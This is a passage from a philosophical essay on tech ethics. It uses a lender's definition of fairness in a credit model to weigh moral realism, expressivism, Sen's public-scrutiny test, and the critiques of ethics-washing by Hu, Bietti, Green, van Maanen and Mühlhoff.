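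A defender of the strong reading can still accuse companies of some mistakes, such as lying about an aim, choosing a measure that doesn't serve it, or pursuing two aims that conflict. The managers in the example have done none of these things. The applicant could also say that the managers misuse the word "fair", as a cook who puts chicken in a "vegetarian" curry misuses that word. But the cook's mistake depends only on what other people mean by "vegetarian". A standard can be independent of one company's aims and still depend on other people's, so the last step of the objection doesn't follow.

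Suppose capture is complete, so that in twenty years everybody, including the campaigners, uses "fair" as the lender does and wants nothing more. Nobody has the old aim, and the ordinary meaning of the word has changed. On the strong reading, nothing is wrong any longer. Yet this is the outcome Hu fears most, in which people have lost their ambitions for a better world. If capture stops being a loss once it succeeds, it is hard to explain why anyone should have resisted it.

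### What the mistake consists in

A moral realist accepts the conclusion and keeps the standard. For the realist, the lender owes applicants a certain kind of treatment whatever anyone wants, and in the imagined future everybody is wrong about what it is. Realism deals easily with complete capture, but it doesn't tell us who is right in a particular dispute. The managers can be realists too and say they have discovered that fairness is equal repayment.

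An expressivist thinks the applicant needs no further backing. Her claim that the definition is wrong is a moral judgement, and so is her claim that it would be wrong even if everybody accepted it. She disapproves of treating people that way, even in imagined cases where nobody, herself included, disapproves of it. Similarly, a man who dreads becoming cruel in old age can think it would be bad even if he no longer minded. This is Simon Blackburn's approach, which he calls quasi-realism.

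Expressivists find it harder to explain how the applicant herself could be wrong. Blackburn suggests that people who worry about being wrong are wondering whether they would change their minds if they improved their outlook, for example by learning more. Critics reply that some of her convictions might survive every improvement she could recognise. On his account, she could then never be mistaken about those convictions, although she could still say that other people are mistaken about theirs.

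Hu could adopt the expressivist answer, but she would have to give up the first premise of the objection. An expressivist who calls the lender's definition wrong will also say that the managers are mistaken, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can't be right or wrong about a principle.

### Sen's test of public scrutiny

Neither answer gives the applicant anything new to say to the managers. Sen is more useful to her because he asks how people can test a moral claim. In his view, a claim's standing depends on whether it would survive a discussion open to everyone, with a reasonably free flow of information and no fear of punishment for disagreeing. He distinguishes a society's dominant values from those that would win wider support under these conditions. So a government that imprisons its critics can't treat the resulting silence as evidence against human rights.

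Sen wants the discussion to include views from other countries, because people easily mistake local custom for good sense. He borrows Adam Smith's example of ancient Greece, where parents in most places could abandon a newborn to hunger or wild animals, and custom made this seem so normal that even Plato and Aristotle supported it. Sen thinks a distant view may also help people assess the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and the heavy use of capital punishment in parts of the United States. He adds that criticism dismissed as foreign often matches what local dissidents already think. Similarly, a lender that dismisses outside critics as ignorant of banking might find that some of its own staff agree with them.

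The lender's definition has never been discussed in this way, since most applicants don't know that a measure exists. The lender could publish its figures, explain which reliable applicants lose out, and invite objections. If people accept the definition only when they don't know its effects, that is good evidence against it. Sen's test also works when capture is complete, because it depends on what people would accept if they knew the alternatives, not on what they want now.

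But nobody can hold the full discussion, so each side will predict that it would win. Even a very good discussion might reach a terrible conclusion. Suppose well-informed Greeks had argued for years and still approved of abandoning babies, who couldn't take part. If Sen replied that the discussion must have been flawed, his test could never count against a view he already held. If he accepted the result, he would have to say that the babies had no right to protection. Sen writes that the status of ethical claims depends "ultimately" on whether they would survive discussion, but it seems safer to treat survival as evidence that a claim is right than as what makes it right.

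Sen's test isn't morally neutral either. He notes that anyone who insists that a discussion exclude nobody has already accepted a kind of equality. John C. Calhoun, who thought only some peoples had earned liberty, could have rejected the test for that reason. Sen also expects open discussion to leave some disputes unsettled. People might find that equal repayment rates and equal chances for reliable applicants are both defensible measures of fairness. In that case, a lender who openly chose either one would not have made a clear mistake.

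### Who may speak for a principle?

Hu answers by looking at who is speaking. She argues that companies and elites can never do the work of insisting on moral commitments, which belongs to "all of us from below". She takes hope from protests by technology workers, and quotes the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, who wants ethics to be a "moral compass" and not "just another rubber stamp". On this view, we should distrust the lender's definition because the lender wrote it, and take the applicant's complaint seriously because she has to live with the result.

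This is good advice about evidence. People who suffer from a system notice faults that its owners miss, and owners who profit from it have a reason not to look. But a demand isn't right just because it comes from people with less power. Sen mentions that crowds in parts of the United States have celebrated executions. Or suppose the tenants of a building campaign for facial recognition at the front door, hoping to keep out the relatives of a family from an ethnic minority. They are wrong even though they have less power than their landlord.

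Hu could reply that the family has even less power than the other tenants, so theirs is the real voice from below. That seems fair. But if the tenants were campaigning to keep out a violent gang, few people would side with the gang just because it was outnumbered. We need to know who is wronging whom, as well as who has less power.

Demands from people with less power can also conflict. Drivers for a taxi app may want it to ban passengers as soon as a driver reports abuse, because a slow investigation leaves other drivers at risk. Passengers whose disabilities affect their speech may want a hearing first, because drivers mistake them for drunks. Both groups have less power than the company, so knowing who is speaking doesn't settle what the app should do. Ben Green calls for "potential mechanisms for adjudicating between conflicting ethical commitments" in a passage quoted in the Ford School's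 *Green explores tech ethics and its boundaries in new paper*.

It isn't always clear who counts as less powerful, either. The Google workers who petitioned against Kay Coles James had less power than the company's executives but probably more than most of the people Google's AI affects.

Austin's point about authority helps separate making a complaint from settling one. Anyone with evidence can assert that the lending is unfair, just as people in Boston could say that slavery was wrong without first asking anyone who was enslaved. But only the applicants, or people they have chosen, can accept a compromise, in the same way that only the person who received a promise can release the promiser. When the Center for Humane Technology welcomed Apple's and Google's tools for limiting phone use, it was entitled to call them an improvement, but it had no authority to agree, for everyone with a phone,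 that they were enough.

### Washing, bashing and politics

Some critics of tech ethics distrust ethicists almost as much as they distrust companies. Tafani, in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, argues that talk of AI ethics turns political issues into technical ones and serves oligarchies by "neutralizing social conflict". According to Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), technology companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project. Both may be right about companies' motives. But Tafani also holds that legal tools should be used against monopolies, and this looks like a moral judgement.

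Elettra Bietti thinks that "ethics bashing", the dismissal of moral philosophy, is as mistaken as ethics-washing. The human rights expert Philip Alston, for example, joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti argues that critics of corporate ethics are already taking a position "within moral philosophy—not outside of it". Nobody can judge a technology from a neutral place outside morality, so the critics might as well reason carefully. Her argument supports the fourth step of the objection from error, that critics think companies are mistaken. But it doesn't require realism, because an expressivist can also hold that only moral arguments support moral conclusions.

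Bietti uses surveillance to show what careful reasoning can achieve. People who think surveillance is wrong may have different reasons. Someone who thinks it stops people from developing freely might accept a system that helps people find worthwhile work, if everyone benefits equally. Someone who mainly fears harm will want safeguards against discrimination. Someone who thinks secretly watching people is disrespectful may want a ban. Campaigners who never discuss their reasons might discover these differences only when a company offers them a compromise.

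This defence of philosophy doesn't extend to philosophers working inside companies. Bietti complains that Apple forbade its philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, to make public appearances. A company's ethics board may be free to ask why a facial recognition system misidentifies Black people, but not whether the police should use the system at all. Bietti attributes IBM's 2020 decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition to outside political pressure after George Floyd's death, not to its internal ethics process.

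Bietti's claim that ethics loses moral value when people do it for the sake of outcomes is less convincing. A woman who studies the philosophy of punishment only to get her brother out of prison might still find a sound argument. Bietti's other test, whether people may question what their employer wants, is better because it doesn't depend on their motives.

Bietti cites Green's article *Data Science as Political Action* as an example of conflating moral inquiry with politics. Green argues that data scientists are political actors whether or not they want to be. In the 1920s, American traffic engineers timed signals to keep cars moving, which they regarded as a neutral goal, but this helped turn streets into places where pedestrians didn't belong. Green concludes that people who try to be neutral usually end up protecting existing arrangements.

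Vague praise can hide political choices too. Researchers have used the label "social good" for work on alternatives to prison, and also for a project that classified gang crimes using Los Angeles police data, which Green considers notoriously biased. Green wants researchers to say what kind of society they want, and to judge small reforms by whether they lead there. For example, some reformers want better software for deciding whom to jail before trial, while others want to end pretrial detention. Both groups want to make the system less unjust, but better software may make pretrial detention look more legitimate and so harder to abolish.

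Green is right that a data scientist can't avoid taking sides, but this doesn't make all sides equally good. Protecting existing arrangements is a fault only if they are unjust, and nobody blames an engineer for keeping the water clean. Green also writes that many projects "are not, in fact, consistently doing good" when judged by equality and opposition to oppression. A researcher who cares more about public order could accept this and continue the project. To show that the researcher is mistaken, Green would have to do moral philosophy and argue that equality is the better standard.

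In another article, Green writes that the main dispute in tech ethics is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it. These two questions are worth separating, because a hospital's board may have every right to write its ethics policy and still write a bad one.

Gijs van Maanen would rather speak of politics than ethics, and would start from questions instead of principles. The questions include who does what to whom, who benefits, when to act and with whom. Van Maanen draws on the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on medical research in the 1970s. Its members usually agreed about particular cases, and disagreed mainly when they turned to principles. Similarly, the applicant and the managers might agree that rejecting a certain nurse was unfair without agreeing on a definition of fairness. But that would still be a moral judgement,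 and they could still be wrong.

In Santa Clara University's reply to such critics, Irina Raicu and Jonathan Kwan argue that changing the label is a mistake. Applied ethicists already ask who should have power and which uses of it are legitimate. If critics replace "ethics" with "justice", they must either ignore questions about kindness and prudence or stretch "justice" to cover them. Human rights law doesn't settle everything either, since rights can conflict. Raicu and Kwan are probably right about the word, though they accept that the critics' real target is a timid way of doing ethics. They also say the process matters much more than its name.

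In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) keeps the word "ethics" but wants ethicists to begin with critique, asking how current ideas about AI arose and whose interests those ideas serve before making moral judgements. Mühlhoff recommends thinking of an AI system as a network of machines, companies, users and workers rather than as an independent agent, and justifies this view by saying that it makes criticism easier, not by claiming that it is truer.

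The objection from error applies here too. A company might prefer to describe its AI as an agent because this helps sales, and Mühlhoff needs to explain why ease of criticism is a better reason for choosing a description. Mühlhoff does claim more than usefulness, calling the agent view bad for society and, in brackets, metaphysically wrong. Mühlhoff then looks to a democratic state to control companies' power. This gives citizens a way to act on their judgement, but elected governments can also redefine moral words to suit themselves. The Pentagon's new meaning of "responsible AI" came from a member of an elected president's cabinet.

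### A principles document on the desk

Suppose the engineer who maintains the lender's model has a document that begins "Our lending treats everyone fairly" and a dashboard that tracks repayment rates. The table shows what each view probably implies she should do, and what she might miss if she did only that.

| View | What the engineer does | What she might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realist or expressivist | Asks whether equal repayment rates make lending fair | Facts that only applicants know |
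| Sen | Presses the lender to publish the definition and its effects, and to invite objections from anyone | People who can't take part |
| Hu | Joins colleagues and applicants in demanding a better definition | Popular demands that are unjust |
| Bietti | Works out the reasons behind the principle, and seeks scrutiny from outside the company | Decisions that can't wait |
| Green | Says what kind of lending she wants, and compares the model with reforms that need no software | Good reasons for wanting something else |
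| Van Maanen | Puts the document aside and studies how the lender makes decisions and who gains | Patterns that appear only in the totals |
| Mühlhoff | Asks whose interests the document serves, then supports regulation | A profitable rule that is also fair |
| Raicu and Kwan | Treats the lender's power over applicants as part of the question of fairness | Whether managers will act on the answer |

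The realist and the expressivist give the same advice, so the engineer doesn't have to settle metaethics before she starts. The practical disagreement is over whether to improve the document or work around it. Mühlhoff warns that academics who write guidelines for companies often skip the critique and contribute to ethics-washing. But if the engineer refuses to work on the document, her managers will write it without her. She could press them to add the share of reliable applicants in each group whom the model rejects, which would give critics a figure to quote. If legislators were about to regulate lending, though, a better document might persuade them to let the lender regulate itself. Her choice should therefore depend partly on how likely a law is.

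It makes sense for her to begin with van Maanen's questions, because she can't judge the definition well until she knows whom the model rejects. She shouldn't stop there, because lenders profit from fair loans too. She still has to ask whether the rejected applicants have a good complaint, and she should ask some of them. If the managers then offer to halve the gap between the groups, she can tell them whether the model could do it, but she can't accept the offer on the applicants' behalf.
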